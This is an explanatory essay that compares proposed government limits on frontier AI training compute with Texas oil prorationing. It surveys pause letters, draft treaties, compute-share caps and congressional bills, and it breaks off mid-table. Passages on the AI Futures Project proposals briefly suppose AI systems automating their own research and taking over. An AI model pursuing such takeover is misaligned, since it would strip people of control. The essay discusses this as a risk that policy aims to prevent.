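# Government Caps on Frontier AI Training Compute, Modelled on Oil Prorationing

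## How did oil prorationing work, and what would it ration in AI?

Under prorationing, a state limits its total oil output and divides the permitted amount among its fields and wells. Texas, the largest American oil state, did this from the 1930s until March 1972, when its regulator, the Railroad Commission of Texas, let producers run their wells at full capacity (The Texas Observer, 2008). The Commission was an elected board of three members. According to Bond's *Working with Oil and Gas Rules and Regulations*, a Mobil Oil guide from the early 1970s, the legislature gave it supervision of pipelines in 1917 and of oil production in 1919. Each month the Commission decided how much oil the state should produce and how much each well could contribute, which was called the well's allowable. Oil that a producer took or shipped beyond the allowable was called "hot oil", and trading it was illegal.

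Some AI researchers and policymakers now propose that governments limit the computing power, or compute, that companies use to train the most capable AI models. Like the Texas oil limit, this would require a total cap, a share for each company, a way to measure compliance, and penalties. Oil regulators ran such a system for about forty years, in an industry where every firm feared that a rival would pump the oil first.

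### The race to drain a common reservoir

A typical oil reservoir sits under pressure between a layer of natural gas and a layer of water. When a well punctures the surrounding rock, the pressure pushes oil towards the hole, including some from beneath neighbouring land. Courts decided who owned this oil by applying the rule of capture, under which oil belongs to whoever brings it to the surface. In Texas, the only remedy for a landowner losing oil to a neighbour's well was to drill another well and take the oil first, as the law firm Sidley explained in a 2020 briefing.

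An owner who held oil back for a better price could lose the oil. The magazine Resources describes the result as a rush to drill wells and consumer prices that swung quickly between low and high.

The rush also left some oil permanently in the ground. Fast pumping draws off gas and water along with the crude, so the reservoir loses pressure and pockets of oil stay trapped in the rock. In the 1920s the Federal Oil Conservation Board estimated that competitive extraction recovered 20 to 25 per cent of the oil, while controlled withdrawal could recover 85 to 90 per cent. Libecap and Wiggins cite these figures in *Contractual Responses to the Common Pool* (1984), their study of five large fields in Texas and Oklahoma. The estimate for controlled withdrawal looks optimistic even by the standards of modern fields, but nobody seriously disputed that it would recover more oil.

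Drillers found oil in the Hendrick field in West Texas in June 1927 and worked almost without restriction until the following May. They drilled one well for every 10 acres, at $57,000 each, although the rock was so porous that one for every 80 acres would have been enough. Drilling 80 acres therefore cost $456,000 instead of $57,000. The firms also had to build tanks to hold the crude. Storage on the field more than doubled in five months, from about 5.3 million to 11.0 million barrels, at a cost of $3.8 million. The neighbouring Yates field had more oil, but its operators had agreed to limit production and needed only $274,000 worth of tanks.

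Libecap and Wiggins think the Yates operators reached a private agreement because there were few of them. The operators made the agreement within two months of the field's discovery and kept to it, while the firms on Hendrick and East Texas never completed one. Libecap and Wiggins measure a field's concentration by the number of equal-sized firms that would make it equally concentrated. That number was 1.9 on Yates in September 1927, when six firms held wells, and 10 on Hendrick. On East Texas, the largest field of all, it was 64.6 in March 1931, when 147 firms were at work.

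Five fields make a small sample, but there is a simple model behind the pattern. A firm that pumps harder raises the cost of extraction for everyone on the reservoir, itself included. Write p for the price of oil, C for the firm's average cost per barrel, Q for the whole field's output and S for the firm's share of it. The firm makes the most money where

p = C + S × Q × (the rise in C for each extra barrel the firm pumps).

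The last term is the damage the firm does to its own other barrels. This damage is large for a firm with half the field but very small for a firm with one per cent, which keeps pumping until its average cost reaches the price. Large firms therefore wanted limits, and small ones had reason to resist them. If the large firms cut back alone, the small ones pumped more.

One firm could have bought out the others in a field, or they could all have handed the field to a single operator and split the proceeds, an arrangement called unitization. Both routes required everyone to agree on what each tract was worth while the oil was still underground. By 1947 only 12 of some 3,000 American fields were fully unitized. Prorationing required less agreement, because each firm kept its own land and received a quota, and nobody had to settle the final value of any tract. Where firms could not keep even to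 quotas on their own, they lobbied the state to enforce them.

### A month in Texas

Texas had the authority to limit oil production because state law forbids the waste of oil and, as Sidley points out, counts production above "reasonable market demand" as waste. A Texas court ruled in 1941 that this demand meant the oil reasonably needed for current consumption, plus a reasonable amount for storage and working stocks. The Commission had to estimate that amount every month.

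The Texas Railroad Commission started with a federal estimate of market demand for crude from the producing states, made by the Bureau of Mines in the Interior Department. The estimate did not bind Texas. The principal buyers of Texas crude then submitted nominations, or statements of how much oil they wanted to buy in the coming month. According to Bond, the Commission set its final percentage in line with these nominations.

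The next step was a hearing. According to Gilmore's *A Summary of Shutdown Orders and Proration in Texas* (1945), each month during the Second World War the Commission took evidence on present or imminent waste, then issued an order that limited output to market demand and divided it among the fields. Other states had similar procedures, and the *New Mexico Administrative Code* still includes one. If the state's wells could produce more than reasonable demand, regulators must call a hearing and may order a cut.

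According to WellWiki's *Railroad Commission of Texas*, the commissioners set the state's total by estimating market demand and subtracting the supply they did not control. That supply included production in other states and imports. In the 1960s, federal policy made imports easier to predict. A former oil company planner recalls in World Oil's *Railroad Commission can help to solve overproduction in tandem with other entities* that Washington limited imports east of the Rockies to 20 per cent of demand and issued tickets to refineries each month.

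Some wells inside Texas were also exempt from the percentage cut. Bond's list includes marginal wells (weak ones that needed artificial lift), discovery wells in new fields and certain county fields. The Commission had to subtract their output from the total before it could work out what was left for everyone else. New Mexico's *Allowable Calculation Policy* uses a similar method for its prorated pools, subtracting the production of marginal wells from the purchasers' total nominations and dividing the remainder.

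The Commission then compared the remainder with what the other wells could produce under their schedules, which set each well's daily maximum mostly by its depth and acreage. In a given month, every prorated well in the state was allowed to produce the same percentage of its maximum. This percentage was the market demand factor.

An invented month shows the arithmetic. Suppose that the market wants 3.0 million barrels a day from Texas, that exempt wells will supply 1.0 million, and that the schedules of all the other wells add up to 5.0 million. Then

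market demand factor = (3.0 − 1.0) ÷ 5.0 = 0.40, or 40 per cent.

At a factor of 40 per cent, a well with a schedule of 100 barrels a day may produce 40. If demand drops by a tenth, from 3.0 million barrels to 2.7 million, the factor falls to 34 per cent. The well's output falls by 15 per cent, to 34 barrels, because the non-exempt wells absorb the whole reduction. If demand instead stays at 3.0 million but new drilling adds 1.0 million barrels to the schedules, the factor falls to about 33 per cent, and every existing non-exempt well must produce less to make room for the new ones.

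Actual factors went lower than this. For 1965, Pierce (1987), in *State Non-Utility Regulation of Natural Gas Production, Transportation and Marketing*, gives 29 per cent for Texas, 33 for Louisiana and 27 for Oklahoma. The Texas schedule that year set a maximum of 172 barrels a day for a well between 9,500 and 10,000 feet deep on 40 acres, so at 29 per cent the well could produce about 50 barrels a day.

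The percentage dates only from January 1963. Before that, the Commission limited the number of days each month on which a well could produce at its scheduled rate, and the well had to stay shut on the others. *Suggested Method Prorating Market Loss*, an exhibit from a New Mexico hearing, contains a Texas order on production in May 1956, when the statewide pattern was 16 producing days and 15 days shut. At an emergency hearing on 7 May, the Commission learned that Cities Service Oil Company could buy only 80 per cent of its normal quantity from six West Texas fields. It cut four of the fields to 15 producing days, another to 13 and the Block 12 field to 7, so that the company's purchases would fall proportionately across them. Because the Commission had to issue a new order every month anyway, it could quickly correct for wrong forecasts and nominations.

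### Waste in the rock and waste in the market

Texas limited a well's output for two reasons, which led to different ceilings. The physical ceiling was the reservoir's maximum efficient rate, the fastest rate at which firms can produce from it without losing oil they could otherwise recover. This rate depends on the rock, the pressure and the fluids, and an engineer can estimate it without knowing how much oil refiners plan to buy. According to WellWiki, the Commission tried to keep every well at or below this rate when it divided the Texas total among fields and wells.

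The state's limit on gas worked similarly. Gas helps push oil up the well, so a well that releases a lot of gas with each barrel uses up pressure that neighbouring wells depend on. The standard limit was 2,000 cubic feet of gas per barrel. In Bond's example, each well in a field with a top allowable of 80 barrels a day has a daily gas limit of 160,000 cubic feet. A well that releases 4,000 cubic feet per barrel reaches that limit after 40 barrels and must stop for the day, even if buyers want more.

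The other ceiling was market demand, which changed with how much buyers wanted. It could limit a field's output even when the reservoir was in no danger. The lower ceiling applied. Texas gas law states this rule in *Tex. Nat. Res. Code § 86.086*, which sets a reservoir's monthly allowable at the lawful market demand or the volume that producers can take without waste, "whichever is the smaller quantity".

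The essay *Historical Transformations in the Oil Price Regime* describes the market-demand ceiling as the more contentious of the two. It was contentious because producing fewer barrels raised prices. The official purpose was conservation, and the United States Supreme Court upheld Oklahoma's version of the system in 1932. Pierce argues instead that Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana were running a cartel, with prorationing as their main tool. The three states held about three quarters of American oil reserves in the early 1960s, and their percentages stayed very close for decades.

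The closeness of the states' percentages alone proves little, since states that sell into one national market might reach similar figures without collusion. The size of the cuts is stronger evidence. The losses at Hendrick are a good argument for stopping a drilling race, but they do not explain why a well should run at 29 per cent of its scheduled rate, a figure that has to be explained by the price of oil.

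### Training compute and the chips behind it

To make an AI model, a developer runs a program over a very large body of data and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues name three technical inputs to this process: data, algorithms and compute. Algorithms are the procedures that turn data into a working model, and compute is the hardware's capacity to run them. For the most advanced systems, more compute has predictably meant better general performance.

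Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Its unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The operations run on specialised processors called AI chips. A large training run needs thousands of these chips, wired together in a data centre that uses a great deal of electricity.

Engineers also count in chip-hours. A chip-hour is one AI chip running for one hour, usually converted to a standard chip such as Nvidia's H100. At 400 trillion operations a second, a plausible sustained rate for an H100 during training, one chip-hour amounts to 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP. A training run of 10^26 FLOP then takes about 69 million chip-hours, or 29 days on 100,000 chips. In the comparison with oil, the FLOP corresponds to the barrel, and the chip-hour is closer to the producing day, the unit Texas used to ration oil before 1963.

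The same kind of chips that train AI models also run many copies of them for customers. Most proposals would limit only capabilities R&D, meaning the research, experiments and training that make models more capable. Regulators would therefore have to separate the computing used for R&D from the computing used to serve customers, whereas states could count barrels of crude oil without sorting them by use.

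Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the input to AI that a government can physically control. Data, algorithms and finished models are information, which people can copy and share at almost no cost. Chips are objects that a government can keep from a buyer, and the sites that hold them in bulk are hard to hide because they are large and use a lot of power. They also consider compute easy to measure, report and verify. Finally, the supply chain for chips is very narrow, because a small number of firms dominate chip design, fabrication and extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest circuits.

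This argument supports the feasibility of a cap more than the cap itself. Several of the authors worked at OpenAI when they wrote it, and they disagree about which uses of compute policy would be desirable. They say that better algorithms and better hardware, among other things, could weaken the argument. The physical part is the strongest, because a government that wants to ration something needs an object it can find and count, and a data centre full of chips is at least as easy to find and count as an oil well.

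### Why the companies cannot simply agree

Only a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. These frontier developers are much closer in number to the few operators at Yates than to the many at East Texas, which suggests they should be able to reach a private agreement.

At least one AI developer has said it would like the option to pause. In 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of the company Anthropic, published an essay on AI systems that might one day design their own successors. In it, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It added that a pause by one company alone would only change who was in front. A landowner in 1927 had the same problem if a neighbour was drilling for oil next door. Public appeals have not solved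 it. A 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which works on catastrophic risks from technology, asked all laboratories to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused.

There is also a legal obstacle, which *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) sets out. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing benefits against harms, but they condemn a few kinds without considering any justification. An agreement to limit output is the textbook example. Competitors who jointly promise to stop developing and releasing products have, in form, made such an agreement.

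A safety defence might not protect them. The Supreme Court rejected one from a society of professional engineers, which had argued that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition would endanger the public. The Court called this argument an assault on the basic policy of the Act. Felstead concedes that a court might be kinder to AI companies, because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on outsiders. But a company's lawyers must still consider years of litigation, triple damages, class actions, and state attorneys general, who would not be bound by a federal promise of leniency.

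The legal risk grows as an agreement to pause becomes more effective. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which models are externally tested for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models until the danger is under control. Felstead sees little legal risk when each company decides for itself whether to pause, since there is no agreement to attack. A formal pact risks outright condemnation, and separate contracts between each company and a common auditor fall somewhere in between. The commitments, notices, verification and consequences for cheating that would make companies keep to a pause are also the evidence a plaintiff would use to prove that an agreement existed.

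Felstead discusses a pause that follows a failed test. A compute quota is slightly different because it restricts an input, but it would probably be no safer legally, since a pact in which rivals fix a total and divide it among themselves looks even more like a classic cartel.

If Congress required developers to stop at a given threshold, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, because companies that obey a binding law are not conspiring. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution and the least likely one in the near term. Texas took an intermediate approach. From 1949, operators could submit voluntary unitization agreements to the Railroad Commission of Texas, and its approval brought them benefits under the state's antitrust laws, according to the Commission's *History of the Railroad Commission 1940-1959*. An AI version would need federal action because the Sherman Act is a federal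 law.

Another attraction of a legal limit for any company willing to slow down is that it would also bind companies that are not. Oil producers went to the state for much the same reason.

A government that copied the Texas system would look for a counterpart to each of its parts. These are the obvious candidates:

| Part of the oil system | What it did in Texas | Candidate counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
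| Rule of capture | Gave the oil to whoever raised it first | The commercial and strategic advantage of reaching a new capability first |
| Operator | Held the wells and answered for their output | Frontier developer |
| Barrel, or producing day | Unit of the ration | FLOP, or chip-hour |
| Railroad Commission and its monthly hearing | Took evidence and issued the order | A national regulator with a regular proceeding |
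| Federal forecast and buyers' nominations | Supplied estimates of demand | Forecasts of compute use, and developers' own statements of planned training |
| Statewide total | Fixed how much oil Texas would produce | Aggregate cap: a ceiling on the compute that all regulated developers together may use for a purpose in a period |
| Maximum efficient rate | Set a ceiling by physical waste | A ceiling set by how fast capabilities can grow before safeguards fall behind |
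| Market demand factor | Scaled every prorated well by one percentage | A common percentage of each developer's baseline compute |
| Allowable | Told each well what it could produce | Compute permit: a right to use a stated amount of compute under the cap |
| Exempt wells | Stayed outside the percentage cut | Small developers, academic work or safety research |
| Gauges and shipping papers | Recorded what each well produced and where it went | Verified compute allocation disclosure: regular reports, checked by an outside auditor, of how a developer divides its compute among uses |
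| Hot oil | Exceeded the allowable | Training in excess of a permit, or hidden from the regulator |
| Imports and other states' oil | Reached the market outside Texas's control | Training in other countries |

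## Which limits on frontier training have been proposed?

No government yet limits how much compute a company may use to train a model. But since 2023, researchers, campaigners, company employees and members of Congress have published about a dozen proposals to slow or stop frontier training, or at least prepare to do so. They differ mainly in whether an official would have to check the size of a training run, how a company divides its chips among uses, or the timing of new models.

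### Limits on the size of a training run

The simplest rule is a per-run threshold, which limits the compute used to train one model. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, which had no legal force, contained a rough version. Its six-month pause would have covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and its signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium if AI companies did not stop quickly. They gave no figure in FLOP, so each company would have had to judge for itself whether a planned model was more powerful.

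Later that year two policy advocates wrote a treaty that never got beyond a draft. It would have banned AI systems trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, including military ones. Developers of systems between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP would have had to show that they were following safety rules, such as outside audits and information security requirements. Each member country would have enforced the limits on its own territory while all of them negotiated the creation of an international agency to verify compliance. Members would also have met in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. The ban covered possessing and using a model as well as building one, so it would have outlawed any existing model above 10^24 FLOP.

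*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would let governments stop any training run above a chosen size. Chips would carry tamper-proof limits on the operations they can perform, a worldwide registry would track them, and governments would restrict exports and set quotas for chip production. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^25 FLOP, a threshold common in regulatory proposals, but do not commit to a figure. An expert panel would revise the threshold as new models matched the performance of older ones with less compute. The plan is a white paper by mostly independent researchers, who say that some of the hardware is not ready and that they do not assume the political will exists.

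The most detailed proposed agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition of countries that halts progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. The two countries would be the first members of an executive council because most frontier development happens there. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other countries to join, under pressure from economic sanctions if necessary.

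This agreement bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need advance approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. Under *Article IV* of the draft, the country where a run will take place must first send an international agency all the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP, and give the agency's staff supervised access to the data. The run may go ahead if the agency does not reply within 30 days, but the agency can extend this period as often as it likes, and the country can appeal. Inspectors may ask for copies of the model during training and can order a pause if they see worrying capabilities. The council can also make exceptions by a two-thirds vote, for instance for medical technology or self-driving vehicles, and these may exceed 10^24 FLOP. While the council has only two members, both must agree.

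The MIRI agreement would set a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training, the further training that a developer gives an existing model, for instance to make it better at reasoning or following instructions. Unlike the 2023 treaty, the agreement would let people keep using existing models, however large. Without the separate limit, a developer could add almost 10^24 FLOP of new training to one of those models.

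Inspectors can monitor training only where they know there are chips. The coalition would therefore forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* calculates that a site of this size would take 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. That figure assumes that every chip performs almost a quadrillion operations a second without a break. At a more realistic 400 trillion, the run would take nearly five years. A run of 10^22 FLOP, which the agreement allows, would take only about 18 days. A group that secretly kept more than 16 chips would be a harder problem, and MIRI concedes that clusters this small probably could not be monitored reliably.

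### Why MIRI would set the limit so low

A training run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars, and 1,000 H100s could finish it in a month. Companies began training larger models some time ago. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. MIRI describes both as only near the frontier.

MIRI does not believe that today's models pose the kind of danger it worries about. It wants a lower limit because nobody knows how much compute it would take to produce a superintelligence, or an AI that can carry out AI research by itself. Developers can forecast fairly well how accurately a larger model will predict text, but they cannot tell from that forecast what the model will be able to do. The forecasts also assume that algorithms and data stay the same, and both are improving quickly. A limit that is too low would deprive the world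 of a great deal of useful AI, but MIRI thinks governments should leave a wide margin because a limit that is too high might allow an irreversible disaster, which would be much worse.

Better algorithms are another reason to start with a low limit. MIRI imagines the agreement taking effect one to two years after it published the thresholds. It cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year, though it suspects that recent progress has been faster. At the threefold rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would by then achieve what took between 3 × 10^24 and 9 × 10^24 FLOP when MIRI chose the number. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B both fall in that range, so the limit would set capabilities back much less than it first appears to.

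For the same reason, the agreement also restricts research into better algorithms. A fixed FLOP limit would otherwise allow more capable models every year.

This reasoning supports a low limit, but not 10^24 in particular. A limit three times higher or lower would fit the argument equally well, and MIRI says it is not tied to its figures. The argument also depends on how likely one thinks the disaster is. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable. A ban on million-dollar training runs is easy to defend at that level of risk, but much harder to defend to someone who thinks the chance is close to zero. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement would give up beneficial AI and the American lead, and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

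### Limits on how companies use their chips

A government could limit how much of its compute a company uses to make better models, rather than the size of each run. The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its AI forecasts, took this approach in two of the four options it published in August 2026. Its *How to pace the US frontier* assumes that the federal government would enforce the rules, mostly through outside auditors with extensive access to the companies. The group calls its proposals tentative and says it spent most of a week on them.

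The bluntest of the four is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that a company uses only internally. The government could order each company to spend all its compute on external inference, running existing models for customers. Any chips the customers did not need would stand idle. The group believes the United States could do this almost immediately, and sees it as a stopgap until better rules are ready. Companies could not train frontier models, but their staff could still find cheaper ways to run the existing ones. Companies might also generate training data ahead of time to use once the pause ended.

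Another option would let some training continue. Each company would have to use at least 70 per cent of its compute to serve customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5 per cent for capabilities R&D.

The 25 per cent is for published research because the group expects regulators to find it very difficult to tell safety research from capabilities research, as much of the work is a mixture of the two. If a company has to publish its code and results, the auditor can check that it has done so. A company that used its safety compute to improve its models would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with all its competitors. Some of the safety work would still improve models. When the group modelled the policy, it assumed that this work would advance capabilities as much as another 5 per cent of compute, which brings the effective share to 10 per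 cent.

A company could also exploit the 70 per cent for customers by selling inference to an outside firm, which would use it to generate training data and sell the data back. The group therefore proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on anything their customers produce. It would also start the safety minimum at about 5 per cent and raise it to 25 per cent only when the publishing rules seemed to work.

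*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), published by the AI Futures Project in November 2026, proposed a more direct rule. From January 2027, a company could use no more than 15 per cent of its compute for capabilities R&D, and audited disclosures would show whether it complied. The paper's example company uses 64 per cent of its compute for capabilities R&D and 19 per cent to serve customers, so the cap would cut its capabilities R&D compute by more than three quarters.

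Larsen and Dean estimate that this would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They use that term for a period in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their successors faster and faster. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to establish a more durable policy, such as MIRI's agreement or Plan A, the AI Futures Project's international proposal. The estimate is rough, and they say they are not very confident in any detail of the plan.

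The 15 per cent cap is looser than the 5 per cent cap in the August option, but it is harder to audit because somebody has to decide which jobs count as capabilities R&D. The published safety research was meant to avoid that judgment. Larsen and Dean would count any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer, and they admit that there are many edge cases. But their plan could start without a law. Companies could publish audited figures voluntarily, and Congress could later make the cap compulsory using a process that already worked.

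The AI Futures Project itself points out a weakness in both versions. A constant percentage adds most of the extra time while AI systems are still relatively weak. The group would prefer to have that time later, when the systems are more dangerous and more useful for safety research.

### Limits on timing and risk

The AI Futures Project's alternative to fixed shares would let a company use an AI model for AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would probably have access to a new model before the company used it to develop a successor. The rule would have little effect if AI speeds up research only slightly, so people who doubt that AI will improve itself rapidly have less reason to object. The rule would not limit the number of chips or the size of a training run. Auditors would have to examine how a company's staff used its models and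 decide which uses counted as AI research.

The group would prefer a rule that limits risk directly, if a government could run it well. Outside assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work causes an existential catastrophe over a coming period, and the company would have to keep that chance below a maximum, such as 1 per cent a month. Three companies that each ran this risk for 17 months would together have about a 40 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The group calls the threshold enormously high. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. But in the group's example, developing AI at full speed carries a 75 per cent risk of takeover, so even 40 per cent would be an improvement.

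These percentages are illustrative, and nobody yet has a reliable way to measure the real ones. The group also warns that a hostile government could use risk estimates to punish a company it disliked, because they depend on the assessor's judgment. A limit on compute applies equally to every company, and an auditor can show that a company broke it.

The August options followed a July 2026 statement called "Pacing the Frontier", signed by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. Pacing means deliberately delaying the date at which AI of a given capability is developed. The signers did not propose a particular limit. One bill responding to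 the statement, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that evaluates AI models, to track how far AI systems carry out AI research by themselves.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, considered the letter too vague to act on and suggested a conditional version. The government would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If companies crossed a threshold, the government would give them incentives to move compute and staff to other work, such as serving customers, building applications or making AI research safer. IFP thinks AI might improve much faster than it does today even under this pacing.

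The condition could make agreement easier, because people who expect no sudden acceleration can accept a threshold they think nobody will reach. It also depends heavily on measurement, because officials would have to notice that the threshold had been crossed while there was still time to react. IFP gives no figure for the threshold and instead recommends 23 preparatory steps, including a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI.

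Several industry leaders, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, have publicly suggested that they would support managing the pace of AI. Amodei discussed timing in an essay in September 2026. In December, Axios reported on a pause of 60 to 90 days. If only American companies observed such a pause, it would probably end before a Chinese rival caught up, which Scher and colleagues think would take around six months.

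### What the bills in Congress would allow

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each proposal would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in force.

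The oldest proposal is the FRONTIER Act. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four other members (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill's original text defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Above this threshold, the bill imposes duties rather than a ban. The threshold is a hundred times the one at which MIRI would ban training altogether.

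The duties depend on the developer's size. A company with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past three years would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year. A company with over $5 billion in revenue and over $10 billion in such spending would also have to be assessed by a federally licensed private verification organisation. An official in the Commerce Department could raise the 10^26 threshold by regulation, but not lower it. If better algorithms made smaller runs dangerous, as MIRI expects, Congress would have to lower the threshold.

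Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte is not formally on the new version. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three, because it contains no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model, after checks by independent verification organisations. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The approval requirement does not itself limit training compute, but it could discourage a company from training a model that it might not be allowed to sell.

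The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a limit on compute. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline on 19 November, and a discussion draft followed in early December. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before anyone used them, even internally. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Companies would face civil penalties for violations, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

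One clause, which Hashim and colleagues quote, would let CAISI require companies to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". This goes further than anything in the other two bills. Compute is the most obvious input, so a regulator could probably use the clause to impose something like the 15 per cent cap. The clause does not require CAISI to impose such a cap, and it applies to companies one by one, without mentioning a national total.

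The Commerce Secretary would get the emergency power to halt models almost at once, but most other measures would take effect 18 months after the bill became law. Even if it became law on 1 January 2027, when Larsen and Dean want their cap to begin, most of it would not apply until July 2028.

### Which proposals divide a total?

Few of the AI proposals set a total at all, which was the first step in the Texas system.

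| Proposal | What it would limit | Who would enforce it | Fixed total for all developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | Models more powerful than GPT-4 | The companies, or governments if they failed to act | No |
| Draft treaty, 2023 | Systems above 10^24 FLOP | Member countries | No |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025 | Size of runs, and production of chips | Governments, under global rules | Only for new chips |
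| Scher and colleagues | Runs above 10^24 FLOP, and research into better algorithms | Coalition led by the US and China | No |
| AI Futures Project, minimum shares | Capabilities R&D, to 5 per cent of each company's compute | US government, through auditors | No |
| AI Futures Project, nine-month rule | Use of new models for AI research | US government, through auditors | No |
| Larsen and Dean, 2026 | Capabilities R&D, to 15 per cent of each company's compute | The companies and an auditor, later perhaps a regulator | No |
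| IFP | Risky automated research, once it passes a threshold | US government, through incentives | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Dangerous models | Commerce Department | No |
| MONITOR Act | Release without approval | Commerce Department | No |
| SAFE AI Act | Dangerous models, and possibly growth in capabilities or inputs | Commerce Department | Not mentioned |

A limit on the size of each training run can prevent the largest models from being trained, which is what MIRI wants, but total training compute can still rise. It is like capping the output of each oil well while letting anyone drill as many wells as they like. Licences and delays also apply to one model at a time. The production quotas proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues would set a total for newly made chips. That is closer to rationing drilling rigs than to rationing oil, since owners of existing chips could still use them freely unless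 another rule stopped them.

The percentage caps look most like the market demand factor, because they apply equally to every company. But Texas reset its factor each month to meet a chosen total, while Larsen and Dean's 15 per cent would stay the same no matter how many chips the companies bought.

Suppose all the frontier developers together own the equivalent of 2 million H100s. A 15 per cent cap lets them use 300,000 for capabilities R&D. If they double their chips to 4 million, the same cap allows 600,000. To hold the total at 300,000, a regulator would have to cut the share to 7.5 per cent, just as Texas lowered its percentage when new wells came in. Larsen and Dean's example company would need about 4.3 times as many chips to regain its original R&D compute, which would take a little over two years if it doubled its chips annually.

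A fixed percentage therefore cuts R&D compute once, after which it grows as fast as the companies can buy chips. That may be enough for a plan meant to gain a year. A lasting ceiling would need a total in FLOP or chip-hours and a rule for dividing it, such as tradable permits. Altman and his OpenAI colleague Greg Brockman have suggested limiting capability itself, possibly measured by perplexity, which would leave no compute total to divide.

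## What would a compute allowable limit, and how would its level be set?

An oil allowable limits the rate of production. A well with an allowable of 40 barrels a day may produce up to that amount every day until the regulator changes the figure. Training compute is measured as a total, so a run of 10^26 FLOP is the same size whether it lasts a month or a year. A regulator setting a compute allowable would therefore have to choose both what to count and over what period.

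The units are easy to confuse. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws up to June 2026, expands FLOPs as "floating-point operations per second", which measures how fast a chip works. A statute written that way would limit how many chips a company could run at once, but not how long the chips ran or how large a model they could train.

### Four quantities a regulator could limit

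A regulator could limit the FLOP in one training run, the total chip-hours a developer uses for training in a period, the share of a developer's compute that goes to capabilities R&D, or the yearly growth of any of these. These limits would have different effects when a developer buys more chips.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 H100s this year and 200,000 next year. If each chip performs 400 trillion operations a second, the first 100,000 can perform about 1.26 × 10^27 in a year. The table applies four invented rules to this developer and assumes that it trains as much as each rule allows.

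| Rule | Training in year 1 (FLOP) | Training in year 2 (FLOP) | Largest run in year 2 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No run above 10^26 FLOP | 1.26 × 10^27 | 2.52 × 10^27 | 10^26 |
| At most 438 million chip-hours of training a year | 6.3 × 10^26 | 6.3 × 10^26 | 6.3 × 10^26 |
| At most half of compute for capabilities R&D | 6.3 × 10^26 | 1.26 × 10^27 | 1.26 × 10^27 |
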